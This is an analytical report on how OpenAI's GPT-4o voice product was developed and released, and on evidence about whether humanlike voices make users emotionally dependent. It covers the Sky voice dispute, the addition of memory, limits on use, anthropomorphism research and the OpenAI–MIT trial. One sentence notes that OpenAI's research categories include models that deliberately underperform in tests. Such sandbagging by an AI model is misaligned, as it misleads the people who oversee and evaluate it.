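The rule may soon change again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework as its models approach the critical thresholds. The changes OpenAI has described concern monitoring, security and keeping models under control. It is less clear who will carry them out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this.

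### Should attachment be able to block a release?

OpenAI had good reason to keep the list short. It makes sense to be strictest before release about harms that nobody can undo afterwards. Fixing a model a week after it helps someone make a biological weapon does nothing for the victims, but if a voice turns out to be too affectionate, the company can adjust it for everyone at once.

A rule for blocking releases also has to be based on a test result. For hacking, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 competition challenges, and it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It's much harder to say what share of lonely users may grow fond of a chatbot before the company should withhold it. The right share is probably not zero, since some of them may be better off. Attachment also depends on product decisions, such as the choice of voice and what the app remembers,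 and a framework designed to assess what models can do may be the wrong way to judge those decisions.

OpenAI can find a poor result for an untracked risk and still release the model without breaking its framework. The framework's criteria for choosing which risks to track also favour those that OpenAI has already developed ways to measure. It could test for help with biological weapons in 2024 because it had designed questions with Gryphon Scientific, a company with expertise in dangerous biological agents. It had not yet done similar work on emotional attachment. Changing a voice after release to fix a problem may also hurt people who rely on it.

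In 2024, any threshold for attachment would have been a guess, but OpenAI could have required a study without one. Its 2025 framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for risks that may contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI commits to developing tests for these risks, sharing summaries of its findings where feasible and giving the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The list includes nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform in tests, but nothing about users' relationships with a model. To add emotional reliance, OpenAI would have had to argue that it could contribute to severe harm. The further study it had promised would then have had a procedure and a group responsible for reviewing the results.

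## What changed in the voice product between the demonstration and the release

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice on 13 May 2024 and began releasing it to everyone on ChatGPT's paid Plus and Team plans on 24 September. Between those dates, it withdrew one voice, added five, told the model not to sing, blocked requests for erotic speech and postponed video. No release rule covered emotional reliance, though OpenAI could still have changed the voice because of it. The company gave reasons for most of these changes, but attachment was not among them.

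### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

Many people who watched the demonstration found the voice flirtatious. Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that's totally 'not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson'* described it as "flirtier", and six weeks later Engadget used "seductive" in the headline *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had helped create this impression. In the week of the demonstration, he promoted the voice by posting the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with a virtual assistant. He had called it his favourite science fiction film the year before, according to Fortune (2024). Three months after the post, OpenAI warned that people might bond with the voice.

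OpenAI had offered Sky, the voice in the demonstration, since September 2023 as one of five voices in the old Voice Mode, each based on recordings of an actor. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), more than 400 actors sent in recordings in under a week, reading scripts that included a chat about the user's day. The casting team wanted, among other things, "an approachable voice that inspires trust" and one that was warm, engaging and charismatic. OpenAI later worried in the system card that a humanlike voice might lead people to trust the model too much. Any company would want its assistant to sound trustworthy, so the criteria aren't damning, but they do show that the warmth was deliberate.

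Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the assistant in *Her*, objected to Sky. Altman had asked her in September 2023 to become a sixth voice for ChatGPT, and she had declined. He approached her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration. OpenAI stopped using Sky on 19 May. Altman said that the company had cast Sky's actor before contacting Johansson, had never meant the voice to resemble hers and was pausing it "out of respect". But Johansson said that OpenAI had "reluctantly" agreed to stop using Sky after her lawyers wrote to ask how it had created the voice (Fortune, 2024).

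The Washington Post then examined documents and recordings from the casting, in an article that The Spokesman-Review republished as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The actor's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client, whose natural voice sounded identical to Sky in her first test recordings. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't hire an imitator, although Altman's post suggests he didn't mind the comparison.

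The dispute over Sky was about a performer's likeness, as was OpenAI's explanation for withdrawing the voice. The withdrawal probably did little to reduce flirtatiousness. Popular Science observed that most users hadn't minded, or even noticed, any resemblance to the film while Sky was part of the old Voice Mode, and that this changed overnight with GPT-4o. The actor was the same, so the difference presumably came from what the new model could do with her voice, such as laugh and vary its tone, and partly from Altman's post. The four voices that OpenAI kept would run on the new model too.

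### From the delay to the release

OpenAI had planned to give the new voice to a small group of Plus subscribers in late June. On 25 June it postponed this by a month, in an announcement reproduced by 9to5Google (2024). The company said it needed the time to reach its "bar to launch". It was working on the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", on the user experience, and on the infrastructure needed to serve millions of people without slowing replies.

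The Decoder attributed the delay to safety, which was only partly right, since two of the three tasks were ordinary product work. OpenAI didn't specify which content it meant. BNN Bloomberg called the delay a possible setback for OpenAI in an increasingly crowded field.

The limited test began on 30 July with the four remaining voices, Breeze, Cove, Ember and Juniper. OpenAI published the system card nine days later, while the test was running, and opened the feature to all Plus and Team subscribers from 24 September. "While you've been patiently waiting," the company wrote, it had added Custom Instructions, Memory, five new voices and improved accents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. (Custom Instructions are standing directions from a user about how ChatGPT should respond.)

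Subscribers in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein had to wait. PYMNTS reported no reason for the delay, though European regulation is the obvious guess. The Decoder (2024) reported in an update that Plus users in the EU, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein had access by 22 October, but it did not mention British users.

### The changes and OpenAI's reasons for them

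| Difference from the demonstration | Reason OpenAI gave | What the reason concerns |
|---|---|---|
| No Sky | Respect for Johansson's concerns | A performer's likeness |
| Preset voices only, enforced by a classifier | Privacy, and fraud through imitation of real people | Impersonation |
| No singing, and filters against music | Refusal of copyrighted content | Copyright |
| Blocks on requests for erotic or violent speech | Speech may be more evocative or harmful than text | Harmful content |
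| No video or screen sharing at first | More work needed on infrastructure, usability and safety | Readiness |
| Memory, Custom Instructions and five new voices | Additions made while subscribers waited | Appeal of the product |
| No launch in the EU, the UK and four other countries | None in the announcement | Unknown |
| No flirting, according to one reviewer | None | Unknown |

On the day of the demonstration, OpenAI promised to restrict the product to preset voices, so the restriction wasn't a response to anything the company learned later. Its stated reasons varied a little. At the start of the limited test, OpenAI said the rule would protect "people's privacy", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Advanced Voice AI for Subscribers*, while in the system card it wrote about fraud and false information. Both reasons concern someone misusing another person's voice, and neither depends on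 users becoming attached to ChatGPT.

The ban on singing is more revealing. In May, OpenAI had presented laughter, singing and emotional expression as advances over the old chain of models. It banned singing in the limited test because of copyright, but announced no limit on laughter or emotional expression. If OpenAI had been trying to make the voice less endearing, it would probably have started with those two, since most people are more likely to bond with someone who laughs at their jokes than with someone who sings to them.

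OpenAI's reason for blocking erotic and violent speech comes closest to the worry about emotional reliance. The company wrote that such speech "may be more evocative or harmful" than the same content in text. It thus acknowledged that words can affect people more when they hear them, but it acted on this only for sex and violence. The safeguard checks a transcript of what the user has said and blocks the reply if the transcript contains a request for erotic or violent content. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day at work every night, and gets a tender answer, will never trigger the safeguard.

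OpenAI's reasons for delaying video were too general to tie the delay to any one risk. In May it said the missing abilities needed more work on infrastructure, usability and safety. In September it said only that video and screen sharing would come later, according to Digital Trends.

### Was the voice less emotional by September?

OpenAI may have restricted the voice before releasing it. DailyAI's *OpenAI finally rolls out ChatGPT’s voice assistant to paid users* (2024) noted that the released version lacked some of the abilities shown in the demonstration. Nerds Chalk's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode Review* complained that OpenAI wouldn't let the voice sing, hum or flirt, but still found it "quite expressive".

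One disappointed reviewer is weak evidence that the voice's tone changed. OpenAI staff ran the demonstration and chose the prompts, so ordinary users could easily have found the voice less lively even if the model was the same. If OpenAI did stop the voice from flirting, it may have done so to keep users from becoming attached. It may also have done so because flirting leads to erotic talk, which the company had already decided to block, or because it wanted to avoid more headlines about seductive assistants.

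OpenAI didn't say that it had made the voice calmer, or offer any explanation for a calmer voice, in the system card, the announcement of the delay or the announcements of the two releases. It could have measured the difference by playing listeners the same replies from the May and September versions and asking them to rate the warmth of each. Without a test like that, outsiders are comparing a staged demonstration with their own use of the product at home.

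### Memory, less than seven weeks after the warning

Of the changes, the addition of memory fits worst with the warning. On 8 August, OpenAI wrote in the system card that a model that remembers details about its user creates a potential for dependence. On 24 September, it added memory to Advanced Voice Mode.

Before then, the voice could draw only on the current conversation, as Digital Trends explained. If a woman mentioned on Monday that her mother was having an operation, the version from the limited test would have had no record of it when she started a new conversation on Thursday. Memory made the product much better by letting ChatGPT ask, as a friend would, how the operation went.

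OpenAI had begun testing Memory in February 2024, before the warning, and had given it to most Plus subscribers in April, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. It said the feature would save people from having to repeat themselves. So in September the company was giving voice a feature that text already had, and subscribers might reasonably have been annoyed if they had to say aloud what they had already typed. Users could also delete individual memories or switch the feature off. Memory may sometimes even protect people, for example by letting the chatbot suggest that someone ring a sister they mentioned earlier.

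Still, the warning didn't stop OpenAI from adding Memory to the voice product, or visibly delay it. OpenAI had named memory as a contributor to dependence and said that it needed more research, then released the feature before publishing any. The September announcement quoted by PYMNTS presented Memory as a reward for patience and mentioned no accompanying safeguard.

OpenAI may have acted on the risk in ways that outsiders can't see. It could have trained the model to use memories sparingly in conversation, or to recall a peanut allergy but not a divorce. It may also have rejected a proposal for a more intimate version. Unpublished decisions could also have increased the risk.

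The way OpenAI released Memory also made its effect harder to study. Apart from the small group in the limited test, subscribers got the new voice and its memory together, so if some of them later became dependent, it would be hard to tell whether the voice, the memory or the combination was responsible. OpenAI could have withheld Memory from a random half of voice users for two months and compared the groups. This would not have been difficult, since OpenAI was already rolling Memory out over several days and few users would have missed a feature they had never had.

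### Could caution about attachment have shaped the launch anyway?

There is a decent case that concern about attachment shaped the release. OpenAI held back the voice when it released GPT-4o for text, delayed it for another month at some commercial cost, and then gave it to a small group for eight weeks before opening it to all paying users. It had asked its outside testers to look into anthropomorphism from the beginning, and said in May that they included experts in social psychology. It withdrew the voice that people had found most seductive. It also blocked erotic speech, and with it sexual role-play, which is one of the more obvious ways to start treating a chatbot as a partner. A company that worried about attachment might well have done all of this. It might also have preferred to talk about copyright, since it is awkward to admit that a product could make customers dependent.

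Some of this is consistent with the record. The delay post introduced the work on refusing content with "for example", so OpenAI wasn't claiming to list every reason. A slow release is a sensible response to a risk that nobody understands yet, whatever its stated purpose. The block on erotic speech probably prevented some unhealthy relationships, even if OpenAI had other reasons for it.

OpenAI explained why the model couldn't sing, why it wouldn't name a stranger and why it might hang up on people who weren't speaking English. It didn't say that it had toned down the voice or limited its use to keep people from becoming dependent. The system card was the natural place to say so, and the claim would have made OpenAI look better. Embarrassment doesn't explain the omission, because by August the company had already publicly admitted that people might become dependent.

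The limited test is weak support for similar reasons. Engadget reported that the test was meant to gather feedback, and eight weeks would have been long enough for a small study of dependence. OpenAI reported no findings about dependence when it opened the feature to everyone. It announced more voices and a memory feature, both of which make a chatbot more personal.

The timing also weakens the case that OpenAI held features back because of worries about attachment. Nearly all the restrictions were in place by the start of the limited test, before OpenAI published the warning, so at most they reflect an earlier version of the same worry. Most of what OpenAI added after publication made the voice more appealing. The record doesn't show that OpenAI removed, weakened or postponed any feature because of attachment, though it seems likely that some people there welcomed a slow launch for that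 reason.

### Wider access and a more expressive voice

Over the next two years, OpenAI made Advanced Voice Mode available in more places and to more people. Paying users could talk to ChatGPT through its website from 19 November 2024. On 12 December, OpenAI began adding live video and screen sharing to the mobile apps, though again not in the EU and several neighbouring countries. It also introduced a Santa voice for the Christmas season that day, according to OpenAI. The company gave a one-time reset to anyone who had used up their Advanced Voice Mode allowance, so that they could still talk to Santa.

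Free users also had the feature, at first with a small monthly allowance. Neowin's *OpenAI announces new improvements for ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* reports a 2025 update that made the voice less likely to interrupt people when they paused to think. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, more than 150 million people a week were speaking to ChatGPT, including those who only dictated messages.

The update most relevant to the warning came on 7 June 2025, ten months after OpenAI had warned about a humanlike voice. It gave paying users a voice with subtler intonation, more realistic pauses and emphasis, and better expression of emotions "including empathy, sarcasm, and more". OpenAI advertised the upgrade as making conversations feel "more fluid and human-like", and extended it to free users in July.

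In the same entry of its release notes, OpenAI listed the update's known problems: unexpected changes in tone and pitch, and occasional stray sounds that resembled advertisements, gibberish or background music. The list did not include emotional reliance. Since OpenAI was already telling customers about problems that could make the voice less enjoyable, it could have added a sentence about the risk it had itself associated with humanlike speech, even though release notes are too short for a discussion of loneliness.

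Some updates did not make the voice more like a companion. In November 2025, OpenAI moved voice conversations into the ordinary chat window, where people could read the answers and look at maps or pictures while listening. This may have made voice conversations feel a little less like phone calls. OpenAI made the change so that answers would be clearer, and anyone who preferred the original could switch back. Two updates in early 2026 concerned how well the voice followed instructions, and in April OpenAI brought ChatGPT to Apple's CarPlay so people could talk to it while driving. That July, GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the default.

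### The older voice that users wanted to keep

The old chain of three models remained available as Standard Voice Mode after its successor arrived. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire Standard in 30 days to simplify the product and move everybody to the newer voice. The plan would have left people with only the more humanlike of the two.

Many users objected. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* quoted a description of the old voice as "calm, grounded, and safe", and reported that people preferred both its sound and its approach. Others had more practical complaints. In *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a subscriber to the more expensive Pro plan wrote that the advanced voice sounded more human but gave shallow, often inaccurate answers and couldn't carry out the custom actions their work depended on. This person relied heavily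 on voice, though more as a tool than for companionship, because it suited the way their brain worked and was safer than typing while driving.

On 9 September, OpenAI backed down from retiring Standard Voice. It wrote that it had heard the voice was "special to some folks" and would keep it while it dealt with their complaints about the replacement. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, Standard was still available in the settings alongside Advanced and Live in late October 2026, more than a year after its planned retirement.

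This is the only point in the record where users' fondness for a voice clearly influenced OpenAI's decision about it, and the company kept the voice. That was probably kind, but it also shows how hard attachment is to undo once a product has produced it. It complicates the warning too, because users refused to give up the slower voice, which couldn't laugh.

### Limits on use

Advanced Voice Mode had time limits from the start, which may have curbed reliance by accident. Soon after the release, Plus subscribers could talk for an hour a day and free users for 15 minutes a month, according to Nerds Chalk. In August 2025, OpenAI raised the limits to nearly unlimited use for Plus subscribers and several hours a day for everyone else, which it described as expanding access.

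According to the help page in late October 2026, Plus subscribers could use GPT-Live for three hours in any 24, people paying $100 a month for 15 hours, and people paying $200 for as long as they liked, "subject to abuse guardrails". These limits also seem to have a commercial purpose, which is to limit OpenAI's costs, because a limit meant to protect people from talking to a chatbot too much would hardly disappear for those who pay the most.

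From September 2024 to July 2026, OpenAI listed no break reminder for voice in its release notes, and no time limit that it justified by emotional reliance. But the notes are incomplete. They omit the launches of Advanced Voice Mode in July and September 2024, so OpenAI could have added a small reminder without listing it.

The closest thing to a safeguard was a set of parental controls for teenagers' accounts. Since 29 September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's have been able to turn off voice and memory and set quiet hours when ChatGPT can't be used. OpenAI had connected voice and memory with dependence a year earlier, but it presented the controls more generally, as a way for families to decide how ChatGPT works in their homes. Adults could turn off memory for themselves, but the release notes list no quiet hours for them.

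## Why a humanlike voice might increase attachment

OpenAI's warning assumed that a more humanlike voice could make people more attached to ChatGPT, but did not explain in any detail how. Research on talking machines suggests an explanation in five steps:

1. People apply social habits to machines that give social cues.
2. A voice is an especially rich cue, because it suggests a speaker with a body, a gender and a personality.
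3. Hesitations, warmth and quick replies strengthen that impression.
4. People who have the impression trust the machine more and tell it more about themselves.
5. Confiding in it again and again turns into dependence.

Researchers have tested parts of the first four steps in experiments, with mixed results. The evidence for the last step comes mostly from surveys, interviews and users' posts.

### Being polite to a computer

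The idea that people treat machines socially comes mainly from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people respond to computers and television much as they respond to each other. According to *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), they reasoned that for almost all of human history only living things behaved socially, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour and have had no time to evolve different ones for machines. These reactions don't depend on what someone believes, so a person can know that ChatGPT is software and still thank it.

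In a 1994 experiment, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who then rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, as if people were reluctant to criticise the computer directly. The computer had no voice and never referred to itself as "I". In related experiments described in *Talking body*, people thought better of a computer labelled as their teammate and preferred computers that flattered them.

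The 1994 experiment had only about ten people in each group. When Heyselaar repeated it with 132 people, both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, though participants may also have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite to both.

This result weakens the claim that the response is automatic and permanent. It is less informative about GPT-4o, because the experiment removed nearly every social cue and Advanced Voice Mode has many.

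### What a voice adds

*Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on what makes a talking system seem human. Listeners infer a speaker's height, weight and age from the voice alone, along with traits such as dominance and extroversion. They do this with synthetic voices too. People still heard Q, a voice assistant designed to have no gender, as male or female.

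Hesitations make a voice seem more human. People say "um" and interrupt themselves, and listeners read meaning into this whether or not the speaker intended any. Google built such hesitations into Duplex, its system for telephone conversations, and some people on the other end believed they were talking to a human. But hesitation can also make listeners less confident in an answer, so a voice that pauses and says "um" might reduce one of the risks OpenAI named, misplaced trust, while increasing the other, emotional reliance.

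Quick replies probably matter too, since strangers feel less connected after long gaps in conversation. But Abercrombie and colleagues argue that a system seems human because of many features together, rather than any single one. If they are right, it will be hard to say how much of any attachment is due to the voice, and how much to memory, friendly wording or the use of "I".

Chronically lonely people may be more inclined to attribute human traits to objects, according to a psychological theory cited in *Mirages*, a position paper by Abercrombie and colleagues. The theory holds that people do this partly to make objects predictable and partly to satisfy a need for company. *Mirages* argues against unnecessary humanlike features and reports no experiment of its own.

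### From trust to dependence

OpenAI cited *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) for its claim about misplaced trust. The researchers had 50 people rate three synthetic male voices, one of an older type and two newer, more natural ones, and then had 101 people choose between meals that the voices described. The voice affected which meal people chose, whatever the meals were. This supports the idea that a voice can sway people, but the researchers had picked food because people choose it without much thought. The older voice also spoke at 100 words a minute, compared with 150 and 180 for the newer ones, so speed could account for some of the difference. The paper mentions another study in which people found an older synthetic voice more trustworthy than a highly natural one, the reverse of what OpenAI feared.

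More worryingly, people in an experiment reviewed by Jotwell, an online law journal, tended to trust an audio chatbot more when it spoke in a copy of their own voice. Telling them it was a bot made no difference. OpenAI had blocked GPT-4o from imitating its users, so the finding doesn't apply directly, but it suggests that reminding users that ChatGPT is a machine may do little to correct misplaced trust.

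Trust in a chatbot's advice and emotional attachment to it may also have different causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview from September 2026, describes a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were slightly less likely to. OpenAI discussed both risks under one heading, but a company could plausibly reduce one without affecting the other.

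Some experimental evidence suggests that humanlike machines encourage people to confide in them. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, people reveal more about themselves when a system first claims to share something about itself, even if the claim is obviously insincere. People may confide at greater length in a chatbot that says it also gets nervous at parties than in one that lists tips.

OpenAI's source on dependence was *Friend, mentor, lover*. OpenAI's reference list credits the article to Pentina, Guo and Fan, but the journal lists Xie, Pentina and Hancock (2023). Xie and colleagues interviewed users of Replika, the companion chatbot, and then tested the resulting theory in a survey of other users. Loneliness, trust and seeing the chatbot as a person made people engage with it more, which deepened the relationship and could lead to dependence. OpenAI cited the article in its warning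 about memory, but the abstract doesn't list memory among the causes.

A survey like this can't show which came first. The same is true of *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of 1,131 users of the chatbot service Character.AI. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use it mainly for company. Those who did so reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively or confided in it a great deal. Confiding in a chatbot may have made them unhappy, or they may have confided more because they were already unhappy. The September 2026 overview also makes this point, and adds that few of the studies it reviewed tested the effect of changing the humanlike features. More than two years after the warning, the theory was plausible, but its most important step was still largely an inference.

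### Reasons to doubt the theory

People may become attached to chatbots for reasons that have little to do with seeming human. Ladak, Noh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika for *She's Like a Person but Better*. (One of the researchers, Jacy Reese Anthis, had been an outside tester of GPT-4o.) Users liked the chatbots' emotional resonance and personal replies, but also their constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance", which no friend can match. If availability and tolerance are the main attractions, making the voice more robotic would do little to prevent dependence. Some users fought to keep the less expressive Standard Voice, which is consistent with this.

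The effect may also fade. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it as less likeable and less intimate each time. That chatbot predates GPT-4o, and people may tire of a dull chatbot sooner. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes the idea that people may learn separate habits for dealing with machines. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day might come to treat it as neither a tool nor a person.

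A nearly human voice might instead put people off. Roboticists call this the uncanny valley. People like machines more as they become more humanlike, until a machine that is almost human strikes them as eerie. OpenAI's system card cites the classic article on the subject, but in its discussion of fraud and false information. The evidence on voices is mixed. Cuciniello, Amorese and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying synthetic voices' qualities for conversational agents*, had people listen to four voices and found they preferred the two of higher quality. This suggests that most listeners enjoy a more natural voice, at least for a few minutes.

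The strongest objection is that attachment may do some people good. According to Scientific American, many subscribers to AI companions said they had experienced loss or isolation, were introverted or identified as autistic, and found the chatbot a more satisfying friend than the people they had met. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) notes that many users report good experiences that never make the news, though there is little data on users as a whole. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) mentions evidence of better mood and short-term relief from loneliness, but also reports of emotional dependence and self-harm.

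The same habit can comfort a user and later make them dependent. A widower who feels better after talking to ChatGPT has a good reason to talk to it again the next day. Feeling better in the first week is therefore poor evidence that the habit will still be good for him in the sixth month.

### An automated test of humanlike replies

Researchers can test some of the theory without waiting months. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated test of how humanlike a model's written replies are. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. They looked for 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, such as having had a childhood; claims to have a body; expressions of inner states, such as desires; and attempts to build a relationship, such as showing empathy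 or calling the user a friend.

A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, played the user. For example, it might write that it was burnt out and that life was much easier in childhood, then ask what the chatbot had enjoyed as a kid. Each conversation lasted five exchanges. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions and adapted each to eight situations, from making friends with the chatbot to planning a trip. This gave 960 conversations and 4,800 replies for each model under test.

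Three other language models then graded every reply for 13 of the behaviours. Each grader assessed a reply three times, and its most common answer became its vote. The researchers recorded a behaviour as present if at least two of the three graders voted for it. They measured the remaining behaviour, the use of words such as "I" and "my", by counting the words.

They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and a version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024, two days before OpenAI published the system card. The four models behaved similarly, and relationship-building was the most common group of behaviours. Only first-person words and validation (treating the user's feelings or opinions as legitimate) appeared in more than half of every model's replies. So GPT-4o's written replies were not unusually humanlike for the time. If Advanced Voice Mode carried a greater risk than other chatbots,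 the extra risk probably came from the voice or from how people used the feature.

The models behaved more like humans when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the cases first appeared after the opening exchange, so a test of single replies would have missed them. One humanlike reply also made another more likely.

To check that these counts matched people's impressions, the researchers had 1,101 participants each chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. Participants rated the first 4 out of 5 for human likeness and the second 3.25. This is good evidence that a model's wording changes how human it seems, but the researchers did not measure attachment.

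The test, like OpenAI's own scoring of transcripts, leaves out tone of voice, laughter, pauses and reply speed. The simulated user is another limitation because it can't feel lonely, cancel plans with a friend or come back the next day. A high count also isn't necessarily bad. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that saying "I" is fairly innocuous, whereas expressions of attachment may encourage dependence.

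### Could OpenAI have tested the risk before launch?

OpenAI could have run a spoken version of this test in 2024. It already used automated graders and had a speech generator that could have voiced the simulated user. Human listeners could then have rated the warmth of GPT-4o's recorded replies. The idea of testing models through their interactions with people was also familiar at OpenAI. Lama Ahmad, a contributor to the system card, had proposed such tests in a paper with Ibrahim and others, published before the card. OpenAI later tested replies for emotional reliance, starting with a text model.

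Testing dependence itself would require real people and several weeks, but the number of people is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly 15.7/d² people in each, where d is the difference in standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary). Heyselaar planned for a medium difference of 0.5, which requires about 64 people per group. A small difference of 0.2 would require about 390 per group, so comparing typing, a flat voice and an expressive voice would require just under 1,200 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts. OpenAI's voice persuasion experiment had more than three times that many participants.

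A study of that size, whether done before or after launch, could show whether the voice made people lonelier or more dependent on average, but it might miss rare or slow harms. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial comparing text with two kinds of voice and reported the results in March 2025, six months after the voice became available to subscribers.

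## What the controlled trial found about voice

OpenAI promised in August 2024 to study emotional reliance further, and it published results on 21 March 2025. These included an analysis of real ChatGPT use and a four-week trial with 981 people, which OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT did slightly better than people who typed, provided they didn't talk for long. A revised version reported no significant difference between the two groups. Neither version gave evidence that a more expressive voice made people more dependent.

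### How the trial worked

The researchers asked each participant to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to one of three versions:

- ordinary ChatGPT, which participants could use only by typing
- a neutral voice with a more professional manner
- an engaging voice that was more responsive and expressive, both in its intonation and in what it said

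They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation, which made nine groups. Some participants could talk about anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest got a non-personal topic each day, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology.

The neutral and engaging versions used the same two preset voices, Ember, which sounds male, and Sol, which sounds female. The researchers made the versions behave differently through system prompts, instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompts changed the wording of the replies as well as the delivery.

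Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes: loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialising with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). Emotional dependence covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life. OpenAI's system card had not defined emotional reliance, so having a scale for dependence was progress.

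The participants were American adults with an average age of 40. About 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. They were not especially lonely at the start, with an average loneliness score of 2.22.

### The first results

People who could speak to ChatGPT spent more time with it. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56, and engaging-voice users 6.16, 42% more than text users. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the version probably caused the difference. The extra time doesn't show that people were fonder of the voice, because listening to an answer takes longer than reading it. Comparing the two voices is more informative because both groups had to listen, but they differed by only about half a minute a day.

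Fang and colleagues compared people's scores on the four outcomes at the end of the trial, adjusting for starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. A figure of −0.11 in the table means that engaging-voice users finished 0.11 points lower than otherwise similar text users who spent the same time on ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Coefficient for more daily use |
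|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | No significant difference reported | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

These differences favour voice, but the largest is only about a tenth of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. By comparison, people's loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end with a coefficient of 0.88.

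The advantage of voice also shrank as daily use rose, mainly for the neutral voice. Longer daily use was associated with a steeper fall in socialising among neutral-voice users than among text users (a difference of −0.05) and a steeper rise in problematic use (0.03). Fang and colleagues did not report similar differences for the engaging voice. If anything, the less humanlike voice had worse results, which is the opposite of what you would expect from OpenAI's warning.

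The type of conversation also had odd effects. People who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (0.03), but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Among heavy users, dependence rose more steeply with non-personal topics (0.05). It's hard to see why discussing a subject like the history of technology would increase dependence. One guess is that people come to rely on the chatbot as a tool, and that this also raises their questionnaire scores.

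### The voice result disappears

The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, concludes more plainly that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions." Those conditions include both the voices and the kinds of conversation, so none of the small differences above should count as an established effect. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes remained.

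The first version already gave reason for doubt. A second analysis in it, using a mixed model (a regression designed for repeated measurements of the same people), found no significant effect of voice.

The p-values also look too low for a trial of this size. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect. With about 327 people per version, a difference of 0.04 would normally give a p-value of around 0.16, assuming that final loneliness scores varied about as much as starting ones. Fang and colleagues reported 0.005. This could happen if the regression treated several measurements from each person as if they came from different people, but that is only a guess.

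Adjusting for time spent was also a problem. Voice led people to use ChatGPT for longer, and longer use went with greater dependence. If longer use does make people dependent, comparing voice and text users with equal minutes leaves out one of the main ways voice could do harm. It also makes the groups less comparable, because six minutes a day was about average for people using the engaging voice, but a text user who spent that long was unusually keen.

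A company deciding whether to offer a voice would learn more by comparing everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, regardless of how long each person chose to talk.

Many people had heard the first result by then. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with the MIT Media Lab, linked voice to better well-being "when used briefly" and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* made the stronger claim that voice mode had helped reduce loneliness and dependence. The joint statement did warn that the findings had not been peer reviewed and should be interpreted cautiously.

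### Why time spent is weaker evidence

The trial randomly assigned participants to type or talk, but they chose how long to continue after the required five minutes. Those who continued longer may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their loneliness.

The simplest possibility is that lonely people talk to chatbots more. Fang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing people who started out equally lonely, but adjusting for starting scores can't correct for changes in people's lives during the month.

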